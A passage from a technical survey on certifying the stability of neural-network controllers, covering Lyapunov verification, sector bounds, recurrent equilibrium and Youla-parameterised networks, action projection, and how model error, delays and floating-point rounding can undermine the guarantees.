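If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1 and the other variables lie between −h and h, the bound on the sum is −0.81 + (n − 1)h². This is negative only if h is below 0.9/√(n − 1), which is 0.9 for two variables and 0.27 for twelve. As the number of variables grows, the boxes must therefore be narrower, and there are more directions to cut.

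The problem is worse when V is a neural network, because its gradient is itself a product of Jacobians, one for each layer. Li and colleagues derived tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of two common activation functions, but still name loose bounds on these products as the main obstacle in higher dimensions. A discrete-time check needs no gradient because it compares V(f(x)) with V(x).

Yarbrough and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty because the gradient is constant on each linear piece of V that they check. Their program lists the pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools. But the number of pieces grows with dimension. One hidden layer of 128 ReLU units can cut a plane into up to 8,257 pieces and eight-dimensional space into up to about 1.5 trillion.

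### Bounds on second and third derivatives

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, reduce the number of boxes by using more information about each one. If a verifier knows a function's value at the centre of a box and that its slope is at most K, then the value at distance r from the centre can differ by up to Kr. Proving an inequality that holds with margin δ therefore requires r to be about δ/K, which takes on the order of (K/δ)ⁿ boxes.

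If the verifier also computes the slope at the centre and has a limit H on the second derivatives, the remaining uncertainty is ½Hr². Then r can be about √(δ/H), and the number of boxes is on the order of (H/δ)^(n/2). With δ = 0.01 and limits of 1 on both the slope and the second derivatives, this reduces the count for eight variables from about 10¹⁶ to 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. A limit on the third derivatives lets the verifier use the curvature at the centre instead of the worst curvature anywhere. To obtain these limits, Wei and colleagues use networks whose weights keep the slope below a chosen value.

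With a two-layer V, checking on a graphics processor that V falls took the following times:

| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 506 s |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | 9.5 hours |

A four-layer V raised the time for the cart and pole to 78 seconds. dReal did not finish on any of the three largest systems within time limits of 4 to 12 hours. α,β-CROWN gave invalid numbers or errors on every system except the pendulum, so the test provides little evidence of its speed on the larger systems.

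Going from four variables to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. If each further pair of variables multiplied the time by a factor in that range, twelve variables would take between one and a half and five years. This is a rough extrapolation, since the systems differ in more than size.

The 13 seconds for the cart and pole can't be compared directly with the 21 hours in the earlier table, because the proofs cover regions of very different sizes. Wei and colleagues certify about 5% of a box with volume 8.9, or roughly 0.5, while Li and colleagues certify a volume of about 306. The two teams also used different carts and force limits.

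For the quadrotor, the entire box has a volume of about 1.5. The arm's joint angles stay within about 30 degrees of the equilibrium. The controllers for both systems have one hidden layer of 32 units.

These proofs allow for disturbances, such as a vertical force of up to 0.025 newtons on the end of the arm, about the weight of 2.5 grams. They leave out a ball around the equilibrium, with radius 0.24 for the arm, so they show only that the state ends up near the equilibrium and stays near it. The program can report success when its upper and lower bounds agree to within a millionth, even if the lower bound is slightly on the wrong side of zero. A run that stopped for this reason would not rule out V rising at a rate of up to a millionth.

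Much other work from 2026 stays with two state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) used mixed-integer programming to verify controllers for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, also leaving out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues) certified controllers for similar systems, but the controllers' hidden layers had only two to four units. Training on sampled trajectories before calling the solver cut the total training time for the pendulum from 34 minutes to under two.

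The quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* also simplifies the plant, replacing the equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines.

### Policies already trained by reinforcement learning

In the work described so far, engineers trained the controller and V together and kept both small. Many robots instead use a policy (another word for a controller) that reinforcement learning has already trained by trial and error. This training often produces a value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state:

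J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀) + γℓ(x₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂) + …

Here ℓ is the cost of one step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count less. J is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function because it is zero at a cost-free goal and positive at any state that leads to further costs.

The discount can stop J from falling. Because J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀) + γJ(x₁), the change in one step is

J(x₁) − J(x₀) = [(1 − γ)J(x₀) − ℓ(x₀)]/γ.

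J therefore falls only if the present cost ℓ(x₀) exceeds (1 − γ)J(x₀). Suppose γ is 0.9, the next two costs are 1 and 20, and all later costs are 0. J starts at 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and rises to 20 one step later, when the cost of 20 is no longer discounted. Without the discount, J would fall from 21 to 20.

Discounting future costs heavily can make an unstable controller optimal. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the example x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + u². The optimal controller stabilises this system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.25, the state grows by about 22% per step, and the controller is still optimal because the discount gives little weight to the cost of future growth.

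Their remedy adds a correction term to J and requires the result, V, to fall only on average over the next M steps:

(1/M)[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀).

The weights σ cannot be negative, and their average must be at least 1. If V were at least V(x₀) at each of the next M steps, the left side would also be at least V(x₀). V must therefore be lower than V(x₀) at one of those steps. The same argument applies again from that step, so V keeps reaching lower values and the state converges. A limit on how much the closed loop can stretch distances keeps the state from moving far between those steps.

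In the first section's matrix example, a disturbance could lengthen at first but was always shorter after three steps than at the start. Its length therefore meets the new condition with M = 3 and all the weight on the third step.

In the scalar example, the standard one-step test proves stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer averages approach the true limit of 1/3. J is a multiple of x² in this example, so it falls whenever the closed loop is stable. The one-step test misses some stable cases because it relies on general inequalities instead of the loop's exact behaviour, and averaging makes the test less conservative.

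Long and colleagues applied the method to trained policies that swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, averaging over 15 and 20 steps. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole, outside a small ball around the goal. They call these policies certified, but they only sampled states at random, which is weaker evidence than a gradient search and well short of a proof.

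The formal proofs cover small controllers, with layers of eight units, that were trained together with V. They apply to discrete-time models with steps of 0.05 seconds. Averaging over three steps instead of one increased the certified volume from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, from 21.8 to 23.9 for a path-following vehicle, and from 103 to 114 for a planar quadrotor. The verifier took longer because it had to bound several future states at once. The averaging weights had to be fixed numbers because verifying learned weights was too hard for existing tools. A trajectory may also leave the certified set for a few steps before it returns, which matters if there is an obstacle just outside.

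The quadrotor has the same mass, size and thrust limits as the one Li and colleagues used. Their region for it is about 58,000 times larger by volume, but the only support for that region is a search that found no counterexample.

### Certificates assembled from parts

Proofs can cover many more variables if the system consists of similar, weakly connected parts. One example is a chain in which each part follows xᵢ(t+1) = 0.5xᵢ(t) + 0.3xᵢ₋₁(t) and the first part has no neighbour in front. If M is the largest absolute value in the chain, no absolute value at the next step can exceed 0.5M + 0.3M = 0.8M. The largest absolute value therefore shrinks by at least a fifth per step, whether the chain has three parts or a thousand, and the proof involves only one part and its neighbour.

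*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this idea to neural certificates. String stability means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a chain, such as a line of cars. The method reuses certificates between parts with the same structure, so only a smaller network needs checking. An engineer can also add a group of parts to a verified network by checking the new group separately, as long as the check accounts for its connections to the rest.

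*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) also combines local neural certificates through a condition on the whole network. The method doesn't need equations for the parts, but it requires that raising a part's state or input never lowers its later states. It proves that the system is safe, meaning that it stays out of a forbidden set, but a safe system may never settle.

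These methods suit a line of vehicles better than a single robot. Moving one joint of a robot pushes on all the others, so the connections between its parts are neither weak nor alike.

### Comparison with real robots

Li and colleagues cite champion-level drone racing as an example of what learned controllers can do. A racing drone is a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, so it has at least twelve state variables, as many as the system for which they have only simulations. A humanoid with 23 motorised joints has at least 58: an angle and a velocity for each joint, and twelve more for the position, orientation and motion of its trunk. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals would give 10⁵⁸ boxes. Long and colleagues say they have not yet applied their method to humanoids or dexterous robot hands.

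Learned walking policies also use larger networks, commonly with several layers of hundreds of units each, compared with 8 to 32 units per layer in the six- and eight-dimensional proofs. Policies that steer by camera take an image with thousands of pixels as an additional input, so a proof for the closed loop would also need a model of how each state of the robot and its surroundings produces an image.

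## Can stability be built into a neural controller instead of checked afterwards?

The verifiers described so far check a network after it has been trained, and they run out of time on larger systems. Engineers can instead restrict the controller so that proving stability takes little computation or is unnecessary. They can bound each activation function by straight lines, draw the weights from a family whose members are all stable, or correct the network's action whenever a known Lyapunov function would otherwise not decrease. Each restriction has a drawback, usually that it excludes some controllers that would have worked.

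### Sector bounds

The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) grows by a fifth at every step if nobody controls it. A controller with a single neuron, u = −tanh(x), gives the closed loop

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)).

The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line y = x, so tanh(x) = s·x for some s between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Control engineers call the region between two such lines a sector, here [0, 1]. Substituting s·x for tanh(x) in x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)) gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − s)x(t), so each step multiplies the state by a gain between 0.2 and 1.2. A gain above 1 would make the state grow, so this sector does not prove that the system is stable.

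The sector is narrower if x stays in a limited range. For |x| up to 1, tanh(x)/x is never below tanh(1), which is about 0.76, so the gain is at most about 0.44. The state then more than halves at each step, cannot leave the range, and converges to 0. Wider ranges give weaker bounds:

| Range of \|x\| | Smallest s | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 0.762 | 0.438 |
| up to 2 | 0.482 | 0.718 |
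| up to 3 | 0.332 | 0.868 |
| up to 4 | 0.250 | 0.950 |
| up to 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.996 |
| up to 5 | 0.19998 | 1.00002 |

Both the proof and the controller fail just below |x| = 5. At x ≈ ±4.9995, tanh(x) equals 0.2x, so the state stays where it is. Any state farther out diverges.

If the control input cannot exceed 1 in size and x is at least 5, the next state is at least 1.2x − 1, which is no smaller than x, so no controller with this limit can bring the state back, however good its network. Detailleur and colleagues give a two-variable example in which x₂(t+1) = 1.05x₂(t) + 0.1u(t) with |u| ≤ 1, and no controller can recover from |x₂| ≥ 2. This problem arises in unstable plants. For a damped mass on a spring, which comes to rest by itself, they proved that a controller with bounded force is stable from every starting state.

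### From one neuron to a matrix inequality

For a whole network, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combined local sectors with a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. The one-neuron example shows how. Let V(x) = x² and w = tanh(x). For |x| up to 1, the sector says that (w − 0.762x)(x − w) is never negative. Adding twice this product to the change in V gives

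(1.2x − w)² − x² + 2(w − 0.762x)(x − w) ≈ −1.08x² + 1.12xw − w².

The right side is negative unless x and w are both zero. The added product is never negative, so the change in V must be negative too. With the global sector, the product is w(x − w), which is zero at w = 0. The change in V there is +0.44x², so no multiplier in place of 2 can make the right side negative.

In a network, each neuron has its own sector and multiplier. The condition becomes a matrix inequality, which requires a symmetric matrix with one row for each state variable and each neuron to have only negative eigenvalues. A second inequality keeps the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 inside the range where the sectors hold. Interval propagation carries that range from the first layer to the later ones. Finding P and the multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. The matrix grows with the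 number of variables and neurons, whereas the number of boxes in the previous section could grow exponentially. The proof also covers the equilibrium, without excluding a neighbourhood around it.

Yin and colleagues applied this to two networks already trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh units. One balanced a pendulum and the other kept a car in its lane at 28 metres per second. They treated the pendulum's sine term and the limits on the controls as additional sector-bounded functions. The car system had four variables, and its proof also allowed for a steering error with a gain of up to 0.1.

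However, the sectors discard information. Suppose two neurons both compute tanh(x) and the controller outputs u = 4w₁ − 5w₂. Then u is still −tanh(x), but the sector bounds do not require w₁ and w₂ to be equal. For |x| up to 1, they allow w₁ = x and w₂ = 0.762x, which gives a gain of 1.39. The bounds now rule out growth only for |x| below about 0.77, although the true limit is still 4.9995.

Further constraints recover some of the loss. For the car, Yin and colleagues added constraints that link each neuron's values at successive steps. The determinant they use to measure the ellipsoid rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. Volume is proportional to the square root of that determinant, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large. The added constraints required one extra state variable per neuron in the Lyapunov function.

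Another remedy is to put the whole network in one sector. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) does this for positive systems, whose states never become negative. In its example, the controller's output must stay between −3 times and −1.276 times the measurement.

Detailleur and colleagues replace the sectors with exact polynomial descriptions of the activation functions where they can. A ReLU unit with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, and no other y does. Tanh has no such description, so they propose a similar activation function that does, cz/√(1 + (cz)²). Their solver then searches for a way to write the decrease in the Lyapunov function V as a sum of squares of polynomials, which would prove that the decrease is never negative. V may itself include the neurons' outputs.

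This flexibility can allow false certificates. For the unstable system x(t+1) = 2x(t), the function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases as the state moves away from 0, because 0 is a local maximum of V. The earlier local procedure avoided such certificates by allowing only a narrow class of functions. Detailleur and colleagues widen that class and also give a version that requires that the state cannot leave the certified set. Their demonstration uses a plant with two variables and a network with two hidden layers of five units, plus two units that limit the output. The plant's equations must be polynomial.

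Researchers still apply sector methods to new plants. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) uses Yin and colleagues' local sectors for a tanh network that controls a reaction–diffusion process from its boundary.

Enforcing the matrix inequality during training is harder than checking it afterwards, because the weights are then unknown too. They multiply P and the multipliers, so the problem is no longer convex. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, note that methods which enforce such inequalities at every training step work only for relatively small networks.

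### Weights that cannot be unstable

Revay and colleagues avoid the constraint by changing what the training program adjusts. The simplest case is the system x(t+1) = ax(t), which is stable when |a| < 1. Take any 2 × 2 matrix X, compute H = XᵀX + εI with a small positive ε, and set

a = 2H₂₁/(H₁₁ + H₂₂).

H is positive definite for every X, so |H₂₁| is less than √(H₁₁H₂₂), which is at most half of H₁₁ + H₂₂. Therefore |a| < 1. For example, if X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then a ≈ 4/6. Ordinary gradient descent can change the entries of X freely, and the system will always be stable.

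A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, extends this to a network with memory:

- x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + b₁
- w(t) = σ(D₁₁w(t) + C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + b₂)

Here x is the network's internal state, u its input, w the outputs of its neurons, and σ an activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1. A matrix inequality like the one above guarantees that the network is contracting, which means that if two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, their states converge exponentially fast. The program sets the matrix in the inequality equal to XᵀX + εI and computes most of the weights from its blocks. The remaining weights can take any value because they don't affect contraction.

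Since w appears on both sides of the second equation, each step involves solving for a fixed point, which a later section covers. If D₁₁ has entries only below the diagonal, the neurons can be computed one after another instead. Revay and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two versions.

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) include every stable linear system and every feedforward network with suitable activations. But a stable controller doesn't guarantee a stable closed loop. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) is stable on its own, and so is the controller u(t) = x(t), but together they give x(t+1) = 1.5x(t), which is unstable.

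### Feeding the network only surprises

The Youla parameterisation, developed in the 1970s, builds stability into controllers for linear plants. It starts from a base controller that stabilises the plant and adds a second, stable system whose output is an extra control input. This second system receives the difference between the measurement and a model's prediction, rather than the raw measurement. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this difference a surprise in *React to Surprises*.

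Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(t), where d is an unknown disturbance, and the base controller u = −x. Let the network add an input v. The model predicts 1.2x(t) + u(t), so the surprise is exactly d(t), whatever v was. The closed loop is

x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + v(t) + d(t),

where v depends only on past disturbances. The network's output never returns to its own input, so there is no new loop to destabilise. When the disturbances stop, a stable network settles and the plant settles too. It may settle in the wrong place: if the network settles at v = 0.8, the state comes to rest at 1 instead of 0.

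If the true factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the surprise also contains 0.1x(t), which closes the loop again. A network that multiplies surprises by k then destabilises the plant once k exceeds 7. The small-gain theorem gives the same limit. It guarantees stability if the product of the largest amplifications around the loop is below 1, and here the part of the loop outside the network amplifies by at most 1/7. If the same network read x directly, the limit on k would be 0.7. Guarding against model error therefore restricts the network much less if it reads surprises instead of x.

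*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) used a REN as the second system, so every setting of the weights gives a contracting closed loop. Training can then use almost any cost function. Barbara and colleagues tested one that penalises only control effort. Applying no control would minimise this cost but leave their plant unstable. The Youla-REN controller kept the plant stable and reduced the cost well below that of the base controller.

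### Correcting the action

A third approach leaves the network free and intervenes when it runs. It needs a control Lyapunov function, a function V that some available input can make fall at every state other than the goal. For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u with one input, V changes at the rate a + bu, where a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g. In 1989 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag gave an explicit input that always works:

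u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, with u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting the formula for u gives V a rate of change of −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative. For dx/dt = x + u with V = ½x², the formula gives u = −(1 + √2)x.

Sontag's formula replaces the network altogether. To keep the network, one can project its proposed action û onto the set of inputs that make V fall fast enough, say at a rate of at least αV. The smallest sufficient change is

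u = û − max(0, a + bû + αV)/b.

If û already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. The same idea works in discrete time, for example with x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). For |x| to fall by at least a tenth at each step, u must be between −2.1x and −0.3x when x is positive. A proposal of −0.5x is accepted, and one of −0.1x becomes −0.3x. If |u| cannot exceed 1, no permitted input meets the condition when x is above 3.33, and none lowers |x| at all once x reaches 5.

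The hardest part of this approach comes first, which is to find V and prove that the available inputs can make it fall. The division also causes problems where b is near zero. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* for projected models of dynamics, where the corresponding factor grows without limit near the equilibrium. Suppose V = ½x² and a network proposes a velocity of 0.1 everywhere near 0. Just left of 0, that velocity lowers V, so the projection leaves it unchanged, but just right of 0 it would raise V, so the projection cuts it to almost zero. This jump can leave the differential equation without a well-defined solution.

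Harting and colleagues also show that if V is forced to fall everywhere, every trajectory converges, so the model cannot represent a system with a bounded region of attraction. Their projection instead makes V satisfy a form of Zubov's equation, which fixes that region exactly. They prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth dynamics on its region of attraction, provided that the linearisation at the equilibrium is stable. This doesn't carry over directly to controllers, because a model's projection can change the velocity in any direction, while a motor can push only in some.

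### Performance and training cost

Barbara and colleagues compared Youla-REN with residual policies, which add a network to the same base controller but let it read the measurements directly. They trained both on an unstable two-variable plant whose optimal controller is itself close to instability, using 100-second simulations and ten random seeds. Youla-REN converged smoothly to near-optimal performance. The residual policies never came close to that performance, and training sometimes produced unstable ones. The residual policies saved after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training outperformed the base controller over the 100 seconds but became unstable in longer runs.

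A second test used a cart and pole with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms, and the unconstrained networks were LSTMs, a common type of network with memory. With a base controller, the LSTM did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles when run for longer than in training. Without a base controller, LSTMs did not reliably learn to stabilise the system, and those that did needed many more rounds of training to reach a similar cost. Youla-REN stayed stable over the whole range of masses, and its cost was very close to that of the best fixed linear controller designed with knowledge of the mass.

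Using surprises as the network's input mattered a great deal here. Barbara and colleagues also trained a residual network with a gain limit low enough to guarantee stability, and it performed far worse. Based on the limits and filters they list, the Youla network could amplify its input about 230 times as strongly as the residual network could. The plants were small, though, and both the two-variable plant and the cart and pole were linear.

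Revay and colleagues measured the cost of the constraints on a different task, predicting the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft. All their models had about 118,000 parameters. A REN needed about as many training steps as an LSTM and reached a slightly lower training loss, so contraction alone cost little. Limiting the network's sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input, cost more:

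| Limit on sensitivity | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| none | 16.2% |
| 100 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 30.0% |

The same number of steps can take different amounts of computing time. Barbara and colleagues note that solving for the fixed point can be slow in large models, and that sparse structures such as convolutions are difficult to build into a REN. The number of entries in the matrix X also grows with the square of the network's size, reaching 90,000 for 75 internal states and 150 neurons.

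### Do the constraints exclude good controllers?

If the best controller lies outside the permitted family, training cannot find it. This is a limitation of sector methods, as the two-neuron example shows. The Youla parameterisation, however, provably includes every controller of a certain kind.

The reason is that stable networks correspond exactly to controllers that stabilise the plant. For example, suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(t), the base controller is u = −x, and the best controller is u = −0.5x, which gives the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + d(t). The added network must then output 0.5x, although it receives only the disturbances. It can keep its own copy z of the state, with z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + d(t), and output 0.5z. This network is stable, so it belongs to the family. To reproduce the destabilising controller u = −0.1x, the network would need z(t+1) = 1.1z(t) +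 d(t), which is unstable and so excluded.

Barbara and colleagues set out how far this extends. In the table, "finite gain" means the total response is at most a fixed multiple of the total disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting state. Contraction here also includes a limit on sensitivity.

| Plant | Measurement | Kind of stability | Is every member stable? | Does the family contain every stabilising controller? |
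|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | partial | contraction | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear | full state | contraction | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear | partial | finite gain | yes | yes, if the base controller also has finite gain |
| Nonlinear | partial | contraction | not always | yes, for a standard form of observer and base controller |

The results require an exact model of the plant and a suitable base controller. If the state is only partially measured, they also require an observer whose estimation error goes to zero when there are no disturbances.

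The last row fails because the surprise can depend on the network's own output when the plant is nonlinear. In Barbara and colleagues' counterexample, the plant is x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + d(t), the observer is a copy of it without d, and the network is a simple function that reacts strongly to large surprises. With d = 2 at every step, two runs from different starting states never approach each other. The estimation error still stays bounded whatever the network does. At each step it at least halves before the disturbance adds at most 2, so it cannot stay much above 4. In general, trajectories stay within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance, and they converge to each other when there is no disturbance.

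A REN with enough neurons can approximate any contracting system of limited sensitivity, so a trainable family of controllers built from RENs can come arbitrarily close to the full family. But the theorems apply only to controllers that make the closed loop contracting, which is a demanding requirement. For example, a controller that swings a pendulum upright from any position normally treats angles that differ by a full turn as the same. If the angle is represented as an ordinary number, the closed loop then has an equilibrium at every full turn, whereas a contracting system has only one. Limits on the motors can also rule out contraction. With |u| ≤ 1, no base controller makes the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) contracting everywhere, so the theorems do not cover it, although u = −tanh(x) stabilises it from almost every state between −5 and 5.

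## What must be assumed for a guarantee to hold?

A stability proof applies to a machine only if the equations in the proof describe that machine. The model has to match the plant, and the target has to be an equilibrium of the closed loop. The controller has to receive the true state, the state has to stay in the region that the verifier checked, and the onboard computer has to carry out the calculation assumed in the proof. Small departures from some of these assumptions do little harm, but small departures from others make the proof useless.

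### The model matches the plant

With the controller u(t) = −0.5x(t), the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) becomes the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), so V(x) = |x| falls by 30% at every step. If the plant's true factor is 1.6 instead of 1.2, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) and the state diverges, even though the stability proof for 1.2 is correct.

Smaller errors do less damage. Suppose V would fall by at least the fraction κ per step if the model were exact, and the error adds at most d to V at each step:

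V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)) + d.

Subtracting d/κ from both sides gives

V(x(t+1)) − d/κ ≤ (1 − κ)(V(x(t)) − d/κ).

Any excess of V over d/κ therefore shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, and in the long run V is at most d/κ. With κ = 0.1 and d = 0.02, this long-run bound is 0.2. If V starts at 1, it is at most 0.30 after 20 steps and 0.204 after 50. The system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.02 meets the long-run bound exactly, since it converges to 0.2 rather than 0.

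Slow convergence makes a loop more sensitive to error. With κ = 0.01, the same d allows V to reach 2. A state in the certified region, where V is at most ρ, is guaranteed to stay there only if d is at most κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, this limit is 0.015, so a disturbance of 0.02 could push the state out of the region.

In 1989 Sontag named the general property input-to-state stability. It means that the distance from the equilibrium is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and decays to zero over time, and the second grows with the largest disturbance and is zero if there is no disturbance.

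The proofs by Wei and colleagues allow for disturbances but exclude a ball around the equilibrium. If the ball has radius μ, the state can still end up farther than μ from the equilibrium, because the proofs show only that it ends up in a sublevel set of V, which can extend beyond the ball. For example, if V = x₁² + 4x₂² and μ = 0.1, the largest value of V in the ball is 0.04, and the set where V ≤ 0.04 extends to |x₁| = 0.2.

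Their method can also treat model error as a disturbance if there is a rigorous bound on it. Suppose the error is zero at the equilibrium and changes at a rate of at most K₁ with the state and K₂ with the input. If the controller's slope is at most γ, the error at x is at most (K₁ + K₂γ)‖x‖, so the guarantee must cover larger errors when the controller is steeper. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as strong as this bound. For example, a bound that holds with 95% probability gives a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

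### The target is an equilibrium

If the closed loop does not stay at the target once it is there, no function V can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at that point. V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so it increases when the state leaves the target, which the conditions do not allow.

Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems did not ensure this condition, which makes their convergence guarantees unsound. The first was *Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang, Roohi and Gao. Its published code used a controller without constant terms, which always outputs zero at the target. That is correct for a pendulum, which needs no torque to balance exactly upright, but not for a vehicle following a circular path, which has to keep its wheels turned even when exactly on the path.

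The second method, by Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab, included no special step to make the controller output the correct input at the target, and none of its released controllers did so. For a mass on a line, pushed by a force of at most 1, the controller output 0.3733 at the target instead of 0, so it would push a mass at rest there off the target with more than a third of the full force. For a standard test oscillator, the controller output −0.0633 instead of 0.

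A verifier can miss this error if it leaves out a neighbourhood of the target. Suppose the target is 0 and the loop is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.02. |x| falls at every state farther than 0.2 from 0, so a check that leaves out the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 passes. The state does converge to a point in that interval, but that point is 0.2, at the edge, rather than the target.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem with the correction described in the first section, adapted to a motor of limited strength:

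u(x) = c·tanh(φ(x) − φ(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)),

where φ is the network, u* is the input that holds the plant at the target x*, and c is the largest input the motor can deliver. But u* itself comes from the model. In their three-dimensional quadrotor, each rotor has to carry a quarter of the weight, or 1.19 newtons. If the real drone is 5% heavier, this thrust lets it accelerate downwards from the target at about 0.47 metres per second squared. If it settles at all, it settles somewhere else, where the controller supplies the missing thrust.

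Another option is to locate the actual equilibrium, as *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) does for controllers whose design does not fix the input at the target. A root-finding program finds an equilibrium near the target, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there show whether it is stable. An engineer can then judge whether the equilibrium is close enough to the target to be useful.

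### The controller receives the state, and the state stays in range

Most of the certificates assume that the controller reads the exact current state. A reading error acts like a disturbance. If the controller u = −0.5x reads x with an error of at most e, this adds a disturbance of at most 0.5e per step to the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). Here κ is 0.3, so the state ends up within 0.5e/0.3, or about 1.7e, of the target.

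A delay can do more harm. With u = −x and an up-to-date reading, the same plant follows x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) and converges quickly. If each reading is one step old, it follows

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − x(t−1).

Starting from 1 at two successive steps, the state goes through 0.2, −0.76, −1.11, −0.57, 0.42 and 1.08, and the oscillation never dies out.

A guarantee covers a delay or a sensor only if the proof includes it in the closed loop. For a one-step delay, this means adding the previous state to the state variables, and for a sensor, it means adding the observer that estimates the state. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included planar quadrotor problems in which the controller reads the state directly and others in which the verifier must also handle a small observer network.

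The proofs also cover only a bounded region. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, explain that this is unavoidable for interval-based solvers if the equations contain functions such as sine or tanh. Over unbounded space the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly.

The bounded region can be small. In one example, an electromagnet holds an iron ball in the air with a target gap of 7 millimetres. The box checked in the proof allows the gap to differ from the target by at most 1.5 millimetres, and the guarantee covers only a sublevel set inside that box. If a knock moves the ball 2 millimetres away from the target, the proof no longer applies, although the controller may still bring the ball back.

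### The deployed arithmetic matches the verified arithmetic

Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can affect the result. Working from left to right in the usual 64-bit format, a computer gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to show why a deployed network differs mathematically from the one in the proof. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can return different outputs for the same input.

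Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations, but there the remedy is well understood. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that rounds every bound outwards, so that the true value always lies within the bounds. The verifier may reject a candidate contraction certificate using ordinary arithmetic, but it can accept one only by using the outward-rounded bounds. It treats the stored parameters as exact real numbers, so its proof is still about exact arithmetic.

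Rounding in the deployed network needs a separate argument. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound the network as computed in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the deployed one. They built networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the operations, and all the verifiers they tested missed the change.

Those networks were sabotaged on purpose. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters in ordinary ones. Both works concern classifiers, not controllers. The certificates guarantee that no change to an image smaller than a given radius will change its class. Murray tested a certifier that was itself formally verified and does its own calculations exactly, and searched for images on which the deployed network broke the guarantee:

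| Format of the deployed network | Radii of the false certificates found |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
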